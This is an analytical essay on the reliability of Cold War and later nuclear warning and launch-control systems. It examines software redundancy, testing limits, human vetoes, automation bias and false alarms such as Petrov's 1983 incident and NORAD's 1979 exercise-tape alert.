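Extra computers protect against a broken chip, but if they all run the same program, a mistake in it will make them all wrong in the same way, and a vote among them will not catch the error. The first space shuttle had four main computers running identical software and a fifth running a different program as a backup. Just before its first launch, the computers failed to synchronise, which delayed the launch. Borning explains that programmers fixing an earlier timing error had created a 1 in 67 chance of this failure each time the system was switched on. A single computer would have had no others to synchronise with, so the redundancy made the failure possible.

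Writing several different programs helps reduce error, but the programmers may all work from the same specification, the document that sets out what the system should do. On 5 October 1960, NORAD's warning system indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. A new radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should respond. Five programs written from that specification could all have made the same mistake. A sensor using different physics, such as one that detects missile plumes, would have helped, since the moon has no plume.

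The 99.9% figure came from a calculation that left out the moon, so it reflected only the possibilities the designers had thought of. The same is true of Garwin's 5 in a trillion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that engineers have overlooked something that would cause a false launch in one year out of 100. That alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is about two million times the risk from stray codes and would not be reduced by adding digits to the code.

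Mathematical proof doesn't solve this either. A proof of correctness shows that a program does exactly what its specification requires. Borning thought that programs as complex as those that analyse satellite data were well beyond the proof methods of 1987. Those methods can improve, but a proved program would still have mistaken the moon for missiles if its specification had left out the moon.

Borja and Ramana, two researchers at the University of British Columbia, cite the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999 after its software mistook a disturbance during the descent for touchdown and turned off the engines. The software had followed its specification. They argue that nuclear systems face an added difficulty because some of the engineers may not be allowed to see secret data and so work from an incomplete description. They infer that this probably explains rounding errors in new guidance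 computers for American land-based missiles, though testing did catch those errors.

### What testing can establish

Engineers cannot get around these difficulties by running the whole system and counting failures, because very rare failures take too long to measure this way. If failures happen at random at a rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt), which falls to 5% when r × t is about 3. A test without failures therefore has to last about three times the average gap between failures that it is meant to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 10,000 years, a system would have to run for about 30,000 years without one.

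By this reasoning, the five years without a false alarm that Marsh reported in 1985 show only that the rate was probably below 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months. The repairs may have reduced the rate much further, but five years was too short a record to show it.

Testing a thousand copies at once would shorten the wait to 30 years, or less if engineers fed them simulated events faster than real ones occur. But it is hard to choose which events to simulate, because, as Borning pointed out, the worst failures come from circumstances that designers didn't expect and so didn't test for. If the simulations left out the moon, for example, all thousand copies would pass and could still mistake a moonrise for an attack.

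The system also changes during any long test. Borning cites an estimate that a software repair has a 20% to 50% chance of introducing a new error. Repairs still reduce the number of errors on average as long as that chance is below 100%. But each repair changes the system slightly, so a clean record from before the repair is weaker evidence of how the system will perform afterward.

Peacetime operation is also a poor test of how the systems would perform in a crisis. As far as Borning could tell from public information in 1987, the American and Russian systems had never operated while both forces were on high alert, and creating such a period as a test would be dangerous. He said simultaneous false alarms from satellites and radars were very unlikely in calm conditions, but he was much less confident about a crisis, when there is more unusual activity and the two countries' forces react to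 each other. Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA whom Schaefer quotes, opposed launch on warning because he would always worry that its components "might malfunction at some point", a possibility that no feasible test could have ruled out.

Faults that would cause a failure to launch are even harder to find. People notice a false alarm, as they did the 2s in June 1980, but a fault that blocks a warning or a launch order may go unnoticed until someone needs the system. *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical* describes a case, originally reported by Blair, in which a faulty circuit board at a missile site would have blocked a valid launch order, but had no visible effect because no order came.

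Exercises can reveal some of these faults. In a 1977 exercise called Prime Target, only 38% of attempts to use the Pentagon's worldwide command computer system succeeded. The satellites also detect real plumes from routine missile tests and space launches. These detections show that the sensors can detect a few missiles at a time in peacetime, but they are weaker evidence that the system would relay a warning of hundreds of missiles while an opponent was trying to disable it.

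## Whether people remove errors or add them

The case for leaving a launch decision to electronics also depends on whether people remove errors or add them. In its 1981 study of missile basing, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that nobody could "set and enforce a bound" on the chance of a mistake by people and machines together.

Engineers want an upper limit on the probability of human error that is far below one. They usually get it by listing every way the system could fail, estimating the probability of each, and adding up the estimates. If the list is complete and the estimates are right, the true risk is no higher than the total.

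Nobody can list every way a system with people in it might fail. A computer can check all of the roughly one million combinations of twenty switches that each either work or fail, but twenty officers can make too many different mistakes to list. They might misread a display, forget to pass on a message, load the wrong tape or silence an alarm that has been sounding all night. Even a correct ceiling on errors might not last, because crews change and pick up shortcuts.

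The study attributed this to the different kinds of errors that electronics and people make. A faulty circuit tends to produce random errors, which seldom resemble a plausible attack, but machines can do little to correct errors. People are good at correcting errors, but they also make "highly structured" ones, such as feeding a simulated attack into a live system. According to the study, the risk was highest when a person makes a structured error and the machine can't correct it.

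Nobody can list every possible error for machines or for people. In 1960, the rising moon set off the Greenland radar and produced a convincing false alarm, although no part had broken and no operator had made a mistake. If this counts as human error because the designers forgot the moon, then "purely electronic" error covers little more than broken components. The important question is therefore whether a person in the chain removes more errors than he or she adds.

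### Officers who rejected false alarms

The best evidence that people remove errors is that they have stopped every publicly known serious false alarm. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. NORAD also told them that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records. If so, officers had been routinely catching such errors for years.

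The officers who recognized false alarms had help from other machines. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four incidents between 1979 and 1995 in which officers had to decide whether an attack was under way. In three of them, officers decided not to respond when satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. They knew to check, but they needed a working sensor to do it.

In the fourth incident, the false report came from the satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's warning satellites when the computers reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Earlier that month, the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

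Petrov decided that the report was false, for three reasons:

- His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American first strike would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage.
- The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it.
- After several minutes, ground radar had still not confirmed the launches.

Petrov was right that the alert was false. The sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. Accounts differ on whether he kept the alert from his superiors or reported it to them as false.

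Petrov stopped a false alarm, but nobody knows whether that prevented a false launch. If he had reported an attack, the warning would have gone up the chain of command, and some accounts say that Soviet strategy at the time required an immediate counterattack. If Khromov's testimony is right, leaders could have readied their forces but would have waited for nuclear explosions before firing. Forden also suggests that the Soviet command may not have wanted to start a war based on data from a new system.

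### How much Petrov's doubt proves

The small number of missiles that Petrov pointed to was good evidence of a false alarm. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show five. In the earlier crisis example, an alarm from a good sensor was about 91% likely to be real. Seeing only five missiles divides the odds of an attack by 50, which lowers that probability to about 17%.

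A computer could do this calculation too, if a programmer had thought to include it. Petrov could draw on a reason for doubt that the warning program apparently did not use. But the reason came from his training, and it worked because the fault happened to produce a small number of apparent launches. Forden thinks that if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake.

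The same doubt would have been an error in a real attack that started small. One of the Office of Technology Assessment's scenarios was a "demonstration" attack with 50 missiles, and another included a single warhead that explodes high above the eastern United States to disrupt communications. Blair (2020) says in *Loose cannons* that a few dozen warheads could have disabled the American command system during the Cold War. An attacker who knew that officers dismissed small numbers could begin with a few missiles and gain several minutes.

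The lack of radar detections was also weaker evidence than it may seem. The radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so they would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either. Waiting for them would eventually have settled the question, but it would have left less time to respond.

We can also infer little from the four incidents about how reliable people are. Suppose officers reject each serious false alarm with the same probability, independently of the others. Four correct rejections rule out only probabilities below about 47% at the 95% level, because 0.47 to the fourth power is about 5%. The record is therefore consistent with officers who reject nearly every serious false alarm and with officers who accept one in three.

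### Safeguards that cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. In these systems, parts interact in ways that nobody planned, and one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene, which Perrow called tight coupling. A new safeguard may not help, because it is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

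Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He tested it against the more hopeful view that backups, constant training and a strong safety culture can make a dangerous organisation very reliable. Researchers had reached that view by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Sagan found a history of near misses that he thought fitted Perrow's theory better, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to support the more hopeful view.

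In one of his examples, Strategic Air Command took the sensible precaution of keeping a bomber circling near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could say whether the cause was an attack or a broken link. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear weapons on board. None of them produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, the radar and the bomber might have gone silent together, and commanders would have taken that for an attack.

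Petrov's false alarm also began with a precaution. According to Forden, Soviet designers pointed their satellites at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile stands out against black space, partly to reduce false alarms from light reflected off clouds and snow. That night, the same viewing angle let sunlight reflected off clouds reach the sensor. The June 1980 alerts also began with a precaution, in messages that NORAD sent to check its communication lines.

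The number of working safeguards can also fall without anyone noticing. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that several things would have to go wrong to cause an accidental launch, and that in most past incidents only one or two did. But it adds that failures are routine and that each one leaves fewer working safeguards. Suppose an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each is out of order 5% of the time. The chance that all three are out at once is 1 in 8,000. If one has already failed, the chance rises to 1 in 400.

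Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. If a system runs for long enough, an accident is inevitable whether it happens once in 20 years or once in 20,000. Forden also calls accidents of this kind inevitable, but the four he describes were false alarms that didn't lead to a launch.

The theory does not favour automation either. People add parts and unplanned interactions, but they also slow the process down, which gives others time to notice a failure. A machine that fires seconds after a warning would be more tightly coupled than a chain of officers who telephone one another. Lindsay makes a related point about the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which procedures meant to make nuclear control more reliable make it less reliable.

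### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles on a path away from Russia. Forden says Russian radar technicians thought it resembled a Trident, an American submarine missile, on its way to explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had for the first time activated his "nuclear football", the device that connects a Russian president with his military advisers.

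The radars had correctly detected a real rocket. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but by most accounts the notice never reached the radar operators. This was an organisational failure that better radars would not have prevented. Errors can also come from people far outside the launch chain, such as an official who doesn't forward a letter, and a list of failures that covered only the warning system would probably omit them.

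How close Russia came to a false launch is uncertain. Forden writes that it was "poised, for a few moments at least," to launch a full-scale attack, but he is also fairly confident that Yeltsin's display showed no attack. Russian satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock and would have detected a mass launch. If the display showed no attack, "poised" sounds too strong, though the satellites would have been less help in ruling out a single missile from a submarine near Norway.

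Petrov thought that nobody would start a war with five missiles, but in the 1995 incident the Russians took a single rocket seriously because one explosion could blind their radars before a larger attack. An officer who dismissed that warning because it showed only one rocket would have been right, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real Trident.

The United States later proposed a joint centre in Moscow for sharing early-warning data. Forden was unimpressed, because Pentagon officials admitted that in 1995 the centre would only have helped to deliver the launch notice. But the notice's failure to reach the right people was a large part of what had gone wrong. His stronger objection is that Russia would never trust the United States to report its own attack.

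### When people defer to machines

A person can correct a machine only if they are willing to doubt it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reason to doubt it, can produce both false alarms and misses.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments during a simulated flight. The instruments were always correct. Some students also had a computer that pointed out problems and recommended actions, and it was usually but not always right. When the computer failed to point out a problem, these students noticed it about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students without the computer. When the computer's advice contradicted the instruments, students who had it followed the advice roughly two-thirds of the time.

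In a follow-up published in 2000, with Bonnie Rosenblatt, the same researchers found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow bad advice from the computer or to miss problems it did not flag. Training people about the bias reduced the number who made the first mistake but not the second. The finding about crews is discouraging for nuclear procedures that rely on two people checking the same display.

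A more recent experiment suggests that the bias depends on how much people know about artificial intelligence. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

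None of these experiments involved professional warning officers or a decision as serious as a nuclear launch. The officers of 1979 and 1980 doubted their displays, perhaps because their procedures included checking the sensors. But professionals can also make mistakes under time pressure. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew fired and killed both airmen in the jet.

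A launch decision has the same time pressure. Blair says that the American timetable leaves "no margin for human or technical error" and relies almost entirely on checklists and operations planned in advance. A person who has time only to follow a checklist contributes little of the judgement that kept past false alarms from leading to a launch.

### What a human veto does to both errors

A person who can stop a launch can stop one based on a false alarm, but can also stop a response to a real attack. Suppose the person rejects 99% of false alarms. False launches are then 100 times rarer than if the machine launched on every alarm. If the person also rejects 20% of real warnings, through disbelief, hesitation or refusal, those attacks go unanswered.

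Whether a person removes errors or adds them also depends on what happens when nobody can reach that person. The Office of Technology Assessment described an arrangement in which the president would choose responses in advance and the crews of airborne command posts would carry them out unless he intervened. The instructions could be in code, so the crews would not know what he had chosen. This would allow retaliation after an attack that killed him, but the crews would also launch if he were alive and unable to reach them.

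The table shows the difference if the person is out of reach one time in ten. The numbers are again invented.

| Arrangement | False alarms that lead to a launch | Real warnings that go unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| The machine fires on every alarm | 100% | 0% |
| The machine needs approval, and the person is always in reach | 1% | 20% |
| The machine needs approval, and the person is out of reach 10% of the time | 0.9% | 28% |
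| The machine fires unless vetoed, and the person is out of reach 10% of the time | 10.9% | 18% |

Changing from approval to a veto cuts unanswered warnings from 28% to 18%, but makes false launches about 12 times more common. A president would probably be harder to reach during a real attack than during a false alarm, which would make the veto's protection against failure to launch more valuable. But the risk of false launch would still be large whenever he was ill, travelling or cut off by an ordinary communications fault.

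Another solution is to let more people approve a launch, as Cold War instructions did by allowing top commanders to act without the president. Blair reports that these instructions lasted from Eisenhower to Reagan, and that the commanders delegated the authority to less senior generals and admirals. This made a failure to launch less likely, but it spread the necessary codes through the armed forces, and a missile crew could not tell whether an order came from the president. Blair says the Clinton administration withdrew the authority in about 1993.

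The value of human approval depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. At the rejection rates above, if an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, a person who can always be reached prevents about 490 false launches for every failure to launch they add. If the chance is 91%, the person adds about two failures to launch for every false launch they prevent, so the approval step is worthwhile only if a false launch is at least twice as harmful as a failure to launch.

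The person must also be able to tell true alarms from false ones. In this example, approval is 80 times as likely after a real warning as after a false one (80% against 1%), so it is strong evidence of an attack. An officer who approves everything adds no evidence and only uses up time. An officer who hesitates equally often over true and false alarms also adds no evidence, and reduces false launches and replies to real attacks by the same proportion.

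### A real attack after false data

Hart and Goldwater did not answer their question about a real attack that followed false data. They asked it partly because of "an air of confusion" that they noticed in June 1980, after the command-post controllers had decided the data were false.

A sensible controller would have trusted the system less at that moment. In the crisis example, a sensor that gives a false alarm for 1 in 10,000 harmless events produces alarms that are 91% likely to be real. If controllers know that something is broken and estimate the false-alarm rate at 1 in 100, the same alarm is only about 9% likely to be real. They would usually be right to reject it, but in a real attack the same sound reasoning would lead them to make a fatal mistake.

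There is a little evidence on how people behaved. Forden says that many officers took the June 1980 alert less seriously than the larger one seven months before. This may have been because of the earlier false alarm, or because the numbers on the screens kept changing. But when the fault returned three days later, Strategic Air Command again sent its bomber crews to start their engines. Officers were still willing to take a small, reversible step on data they had good reason to doubt, but that doesn't show what they would have advised a president to do.

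An attacker could create this confusion on purpose by causing false alarms before a real attack. Controllers would be better protected if they had another channel that the fault could not affect. They had one in 1980, when they could look at data directly from some of the sensors.

The senators also asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between following a checklist and using their judgement. More drill should reduce hesitation in a real attack, but it may also make people slower to question a false alarm. Training can therefore move a person's threshold, just as an engineer can move a machine's. Teaching officers how particular faults look on their screens might reduce both errors by helping them tell true alarms from false ones.

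### Whether launch crews would turn their keys

Military training has focused mostly on preventing officers from refusing to launch. Blair writes that a typical missile officer carried out hundreds of mock launches over several years, and that new officers signed documents saying they were willing to launch. In 1973 his own crew received an emergency message to prepare to fire. They took out their keys and codes and waited, and their training led them to expect the order to launch.

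The figures cited for the popular belief that many crews would refuse to launch come from fiction and rumour, and are not evidence of how real officers would behave. The best-known figure, 22%, comes from the film *WarGames*, in which the military secretly tests its crews and hands the launch to a computer because so many fail (Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007) summarises the plot). In an online discussion, *ICBM missile crews refusing to launch?*, someone recalled a similar test in the late 1970s in which up to a third of crews refused, but nobody there could trace the story to a source.

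A story about a real refusal is also in dispute. As *shoot the [lieutenant] if he tries to launch* (2015) summarises it, missile crews on Okinawa received launch instructions during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The senior officer, Captain William Bassett, did not launch because American forces were not at their highest alert and some targets were in countries that were not involved. If this happened, one officer's judgement stopped a mistaken order. However, a historian of the missile force asked veterans at a reunion in 2015, including members of the Okinawa unit, and none had heard of it.

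There is better evidence of crews performing poorly. KCUR's *Air Force Strips 17 Officers Of Nuclear Missile Launch Authority* (2013) reported that the Air Force had suspended 17 officers at Minot in North Dakota after poor reviews of their mastery of launch operations. Their wing controlled about a third of the Minuteman III missiles. These officers had not refused to launch, but an officer who can't carry out the procedure could also cause a failure to launch.

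The design of the Minuteman system limits any one crew's influence over a launch. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle* explains that both members of a crew had to agree that an order was authentic and then turn their keys together, so either could stop their own crew from launching. But a squadron has five launch centres for its 50 missiles, and votes from two are enough to launch, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*.

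Suppose that each crew fails to vote 22% of the time, as in the film, and that the crews act independently. The chance that fewer than two of the five would vote is then about 1%. Even if each crew failed a third of the time, the squadron would launch more than 95% of the time. This calculation assumes that all five centres survive and that no crew sends a command to block the others. A shared reason for doubt, such as a strange order, could also make many crews hesitate together.

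This redundancy protects well against a failure to launch, but it also means that one or two crews that doubted the order probably could not stop a false launch. Senior officials have little more power to do so. Blair says that neither the defence secretary nor the senior generals have a formal role in confirming a president's order. Because the system contained no such check, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger improvised one in 1973, during the Watergate scandal, when he told the Pentagon to contact him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out any nuclear order that came unexpectedly from President Nixon.

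## Simulated attacks mistaken for real ones

Officers who rejected past false alarms had usually noticed something odd. In June 1980 the numbers on the screens changed at random, and in 1983 Petrov's computers reported only five missiles. Exercise data contain no such oddities, because their writers try to make them look like an attack. If the data reach a live display, the computers and communication links can all be working properly while the officers see what they were trained to recognise.

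The armed forces need realistic exercises to reduce the risk of a failure to launch. Crews who have never seen hundreds of missiles on their screens may hesitate in a real attack, and software that has never handled so many may fail. But the more realistic an exercise is, the harder it is to tell its data from a real attack if the data leaks into the live warning system, and the more likely a false launch becomes.

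Suppose that on any day simulated data are 100 times as likely as a real attack to appear on the live displays. A convincing mass attack on the screen then has about a 1% chance of being real, however many missiles it shows. More detail would not change that chance, because a good simulation would include it too. To tell a real attack from a simulated one, officers need evidence that the simulation could not have produced.

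### The alarm of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400 missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Carter that more than 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared on NORAD's display. Odom passed on Brown's report through Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed.

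It isn't certain when this began. The Pentagon announced that a test tape was loaded at 10:50 a.m. Washington time. But the British Ministry of Defence (1979) told the prime minister's office that alarms went off at four British operations centres at 16:08, which was 11:08 in Washington. Perhaps the tape ran for a while before its data escaped, or perhaps one of the times is wrong. (The same British letter puts the incident in October.)

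Accounts also differ on how long the alarm lasted. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, while Brown gave less than six. The two figures may refer to different decisions:

| Time after the alarm | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 seconds | Staff at the Fylingdales radar station in England find their own screens clear and detect a fault | Ministry of Defence |
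| Within 1 minute | Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon notice anomalies | Brown |
| About 1 minute | Inconsistencies begin to emerge at NORAD | Brown |
| 3 minutes | The test data stop | Air Force Historical Foundation |
| Under 6 minutes | A threat assessment conference concludes that the attack is false | Brown |
| 8 minutes | NORAD assesses that no attack is under way | Air Force Historical Foundation |

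NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the outset. If so, they doubted the attack within about a minute and took several more minutes to rule it out officially. In a submarine attack, those minutes could have used up most of the time available for a decision.

### What exposed it

Brown reported that the infrared satellites, their communication links and the radars were all working normally, and that the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected no submarine missiles. Officers outside NORAD could see this because some sensors sent data straight to them. According to Forden, officers reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radars around the country before cancelling the alert.

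This evidence can outweigh even a very convincing display. In the earlier crisis example, the odds were about ten to one that an alarm was real. If satellites that would detect 99% of mass attacks detect nothing, the odds fall to about one to ten. If equally good, independent radars also detect nothing, the odds fall to about one to a thousand.

But an attacker who had disabled both kinds of sensor would also have left the screens blank, so the blank screens were evidence against an attack only because officers could confirm that the sensors were working.

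### Which forces moved

NORAD launched ten fighters: two from Oregon, two from Michigan and six from British Columbia. The president's airborne command post took off from its base near Washington without the president. British commanders ordered the crews of some Phantom fighters to cockpit readiness, but staff diagnosed the fault before the crews climbed in.

Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any American nuclear force, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown's account is closer to the event, although he had reason to be reassuring. Bomber crews did board their aircraft in June 1980, so the organisation may have combined the two incidents.

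*Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), written to brief NATO allies, supports Brown on the nuclear forces, but Pentagon officials helped clear the text. It attributes the fighters' take-off to "an alert prior to that time". Scott Sagan took this to mean a separate, earlier alert and pointed out that there had been none. The phrase may mean only that the fighters took off before officers identified the data as false.

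In the best-known story about the day, from Robert Gates's memoir as quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then calls again to report 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute from telephoning the president when Odom calls a third time to say that other warning systems show no launches. Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, but the November alarm happened late in the morning in Washington. The hour fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 much better. So does the figure of 2,200, because a faulty chip was turning zeros into 2s that day, although the chip does not explain the 250. Gates or Brzezinski may have merged two memories.

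### How the test data got out

According to the National Security Archive, software simulating an attack was being used to test NORAD's new computers, and its output "was inexplicably transferred" to the regular warning display. Early press reports blamed a NORAD employee for loading the wrong tape, which the Archive considers a distortion.

NORAD investigated for four months. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote to the head of the Air Force that a final test on 14 February had not reproduced the failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. Unlike the chip failure of June 1980, the November fault did not recur, so engineers had to block the route the simulated data had taken without knowing exactly how it had got through.

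NORAD officers told Hart that they had earlier recognised the danger of testing on the live system and asked for a separate computer, but the request was refused for "lack of funds". After the alerts of 1979 and 1980, officials approved a separate test facility in less than two months. Hart and Goldwater said this would normally have taken 12 to 18 months. In 1985 the GAO, the congressional audit office, testified to Congress and put the cost of the test facility and the fixes to the chip and test procedures at more than $16 million.

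### Why error checks don't help

The error checks that NORAD added after June 1980 would not have caught the simulated attack data of November 1979. The sending computer would have calculated a correct check for a message reporting the simulated missiles, and the receiving computer would have confirmed that the message had arrived intact.

Encryption and digital signatures have the same weakness. They can show that a message came unaltered from NORAD's computer, but the false attack did come from that computer. Running the data through a second computer would not help either, because it would correctly process the same simulation. A leaked exercise is in effect a common-cause failure of everything downstream of where the data enter.

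For this reason, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) treated the incidents separately. GAO expected message checks to prevent alerts like those of June 1980, and a separate test facility to prevent alerts like the one in November 1979.

### When a test coincides with something real

Sagan suggested that the November alarm could have gone worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment. The sensors would then have detected real missiles. A similar coincidence had already happened on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis.

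Just before nine that morning, operators at a radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. Sagan writes in *The Limits of Safety* that the operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. They became confused and reported the test target as real. NORAD learned that the report was false when the predicted impact time passed without an explosion.

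Looking at the raw data might not have settled the matter, because the radar was tracking a real object. Other radars that should have confirmed or contradicted the report were not operating. The crisis had made an attack more believable. The office that normally told Moorestown when a satellite was due had also been given other work during the crisis, so Moorestown had not received the usual notice.

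A later incident shows that simulated data can also enter at the sensor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes tests at a new coastal radar on 5 March 1980. Two simulations went well, but in a third the system mistook one simulated target for a real one. Because the radar was not yet in service, nobody had to treat this as a valid warning. Less than four months earlier, Brown had told Carter that the possibility of a repeat "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. That rule covered the route the data had apparently taken in November, but not a radar that confused simulated targets with real ones.

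### Hawaii, January 2018

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert that a ballistic missile was heading for the islands and that this was not a drill. The civil defence alert had no link to nuclear forces, so it is not evidence of how close anyone came to a launch. But the Federal Communications Commission's 2018 investigation shows in unusual detail how an exercise can lead to a false warning without any sensor being involved.

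At about 8:05 a.m., during a change of shift, the outgoing night supervisor at the state's emergency agency started an unannounced drill. He telephoned the day shift, pretending to be from US Pacific Command, and played a recorded message. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the sentence "This is not a drill", taken from the script for a real attack. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing shift and was not in position to oversee it.

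Most of the officers listening understood that it was a drill. The officer at the alert terminal said in a written statement that he had heard "This is not a drill" and believed the attack was real. He did not give federal investigators an interview, so they could not test this account. At 8:07 he chose the live alert from a menu that also listed the test version. He then clicked yes on a confirmation prompt that had the same wording as the one for a test.

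The agency soon knew there was no missile, but it had no prepared message for withdrawing a false alert and took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. Afterwards, it required two people to approve every alert, test or real. This guards against one person's misunderstanding, but in a real attack either person could delay the warning.

### Able Archer 83

An exercise can also cause a false alarm if the other side mistakes it for preparation for a real attack, even when no simulated data reaches a live system. In early November 1983, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. Headquarters rehearsing a nuclear release produce much the same radio traffic as headquarters preparing for one, and some of the 1983 procedures were new.

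Relations were already very bad, and Soviet intelligence officers had been told to look for signs of a surprise attack. During the exercise the Soviet Union flew more intelligence-gathering missions and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. People agree that there was some reaction but disagree about what Soviet leaders believed.

In a 1984 estimate, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed more of the evidence and came close to the opposite view. The National Security Archive quotes its finding that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise was cover for a real attack. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), the board also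 thought that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger".

Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet-bloc intelligence followed the Able Archer 83 exercise closely and understood that it was an exercise. In *The 1983 War Scare* (2013), Jones collected documents on the episode and found support for both real fear and Soviet posturing.

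The readiness measures don't settle the dispute. Putting aircraft on alert is reversible, so a commander might sensibly do it even while thinking an attack very unlikely. The alert is therefore good evidence that some Soviet commanders took precautions, but weak evidence that anyone was close to ordering a launch. The board's wording, "may have been", seems about right for the generals, but there is no comparable evidence of what the political leadership was ready to do.

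Leonard Perroots, the chief of US Air Force intelligence in Europe, saw the heightened Soviet readiness and advised against raising American readiness in return. If his commander had raised it, Soviet observers would have seen real preparations alongside the simulated ones.

### Real attacks taken for exercises

Frequent exercises also make it easy to mistake the first signs of a real attack for part of an exercise. In November 1979, staff at Fylingdales doubted the alarm mainly because their own displays showed no attack. The Ministry of Defence told the prime minister that the staff also knew NORAD had just been running an exercise with frequent display changes. They were right to doubt the alarm, and their reasoning was sound, but the same reasoning would have made them slower to believe a real attack that began just after an exercise. An opponent who knew this would have had a reason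 to attack then.

The clearest recorded case comes from American air defence on 11 September 2001, when a NORAD exercise based on a Russian bomber attack was under way. At 8:37 a.m. a civilian air traffic controller in Boston told the air-defence centre in upstate New York that a hijacked airliner was heading for New York City. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) records that the centre first asked whether this was "real-world or exercise". The day's exercise included a simulated hijacking, and according to Michael Bronner's 2006 *Vanity Fair* article on the centre's tapes, the officer in charge of the floor remarked that it wasn't due for another hour.

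NORAD's commander told the commission that it took about 30 seconds to overcome the confusion, and the commission found that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response because more staff were on duty. This is evidence that rehearsal can help more than it harms. But the controller was on the telephone and could answer the question, and a 30-second delay would matter more in a submarine attack.

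The mistake has lasted much longer when the attacker encouraged it. Before attacking Israel on 6 October 1973, Egypt presented its build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise, and for days Israeli military intelligence largely accepted that explanation. Egypt exploited reasonable grounds for doubt: it had held many exercises there before, and Israel had mobilised that spring for an attack that never came. Egypt's use of an exercise as cover also makes the Soviet suspicion of Able Archer easier to understand.

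### What the remedies do to the other error

A separate test site is the best of the remedies. NORAD's facility was physically and electrically separate from the live system, so a test run there could not reach a live display. The separation also makes officers less likely to dismiss a real attack as a test, if they know that the live system never carries tests.

A separate test site can't replace every live test. Engineers eventually have to install new software on the live system, and a program that worked on the test computers may fail when connected to the real sensors and links. Testing the whole chain brings back some of the risk that the separate site removed, but without that test, a fault that blocks a genuine warning may remain hidden, which makes a failure to launch more likely. Crews also need practice in their own command posts, and that practice can be mistaken for an attack,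 as when a telephone call during a drill in Hawaii led to a real alert.

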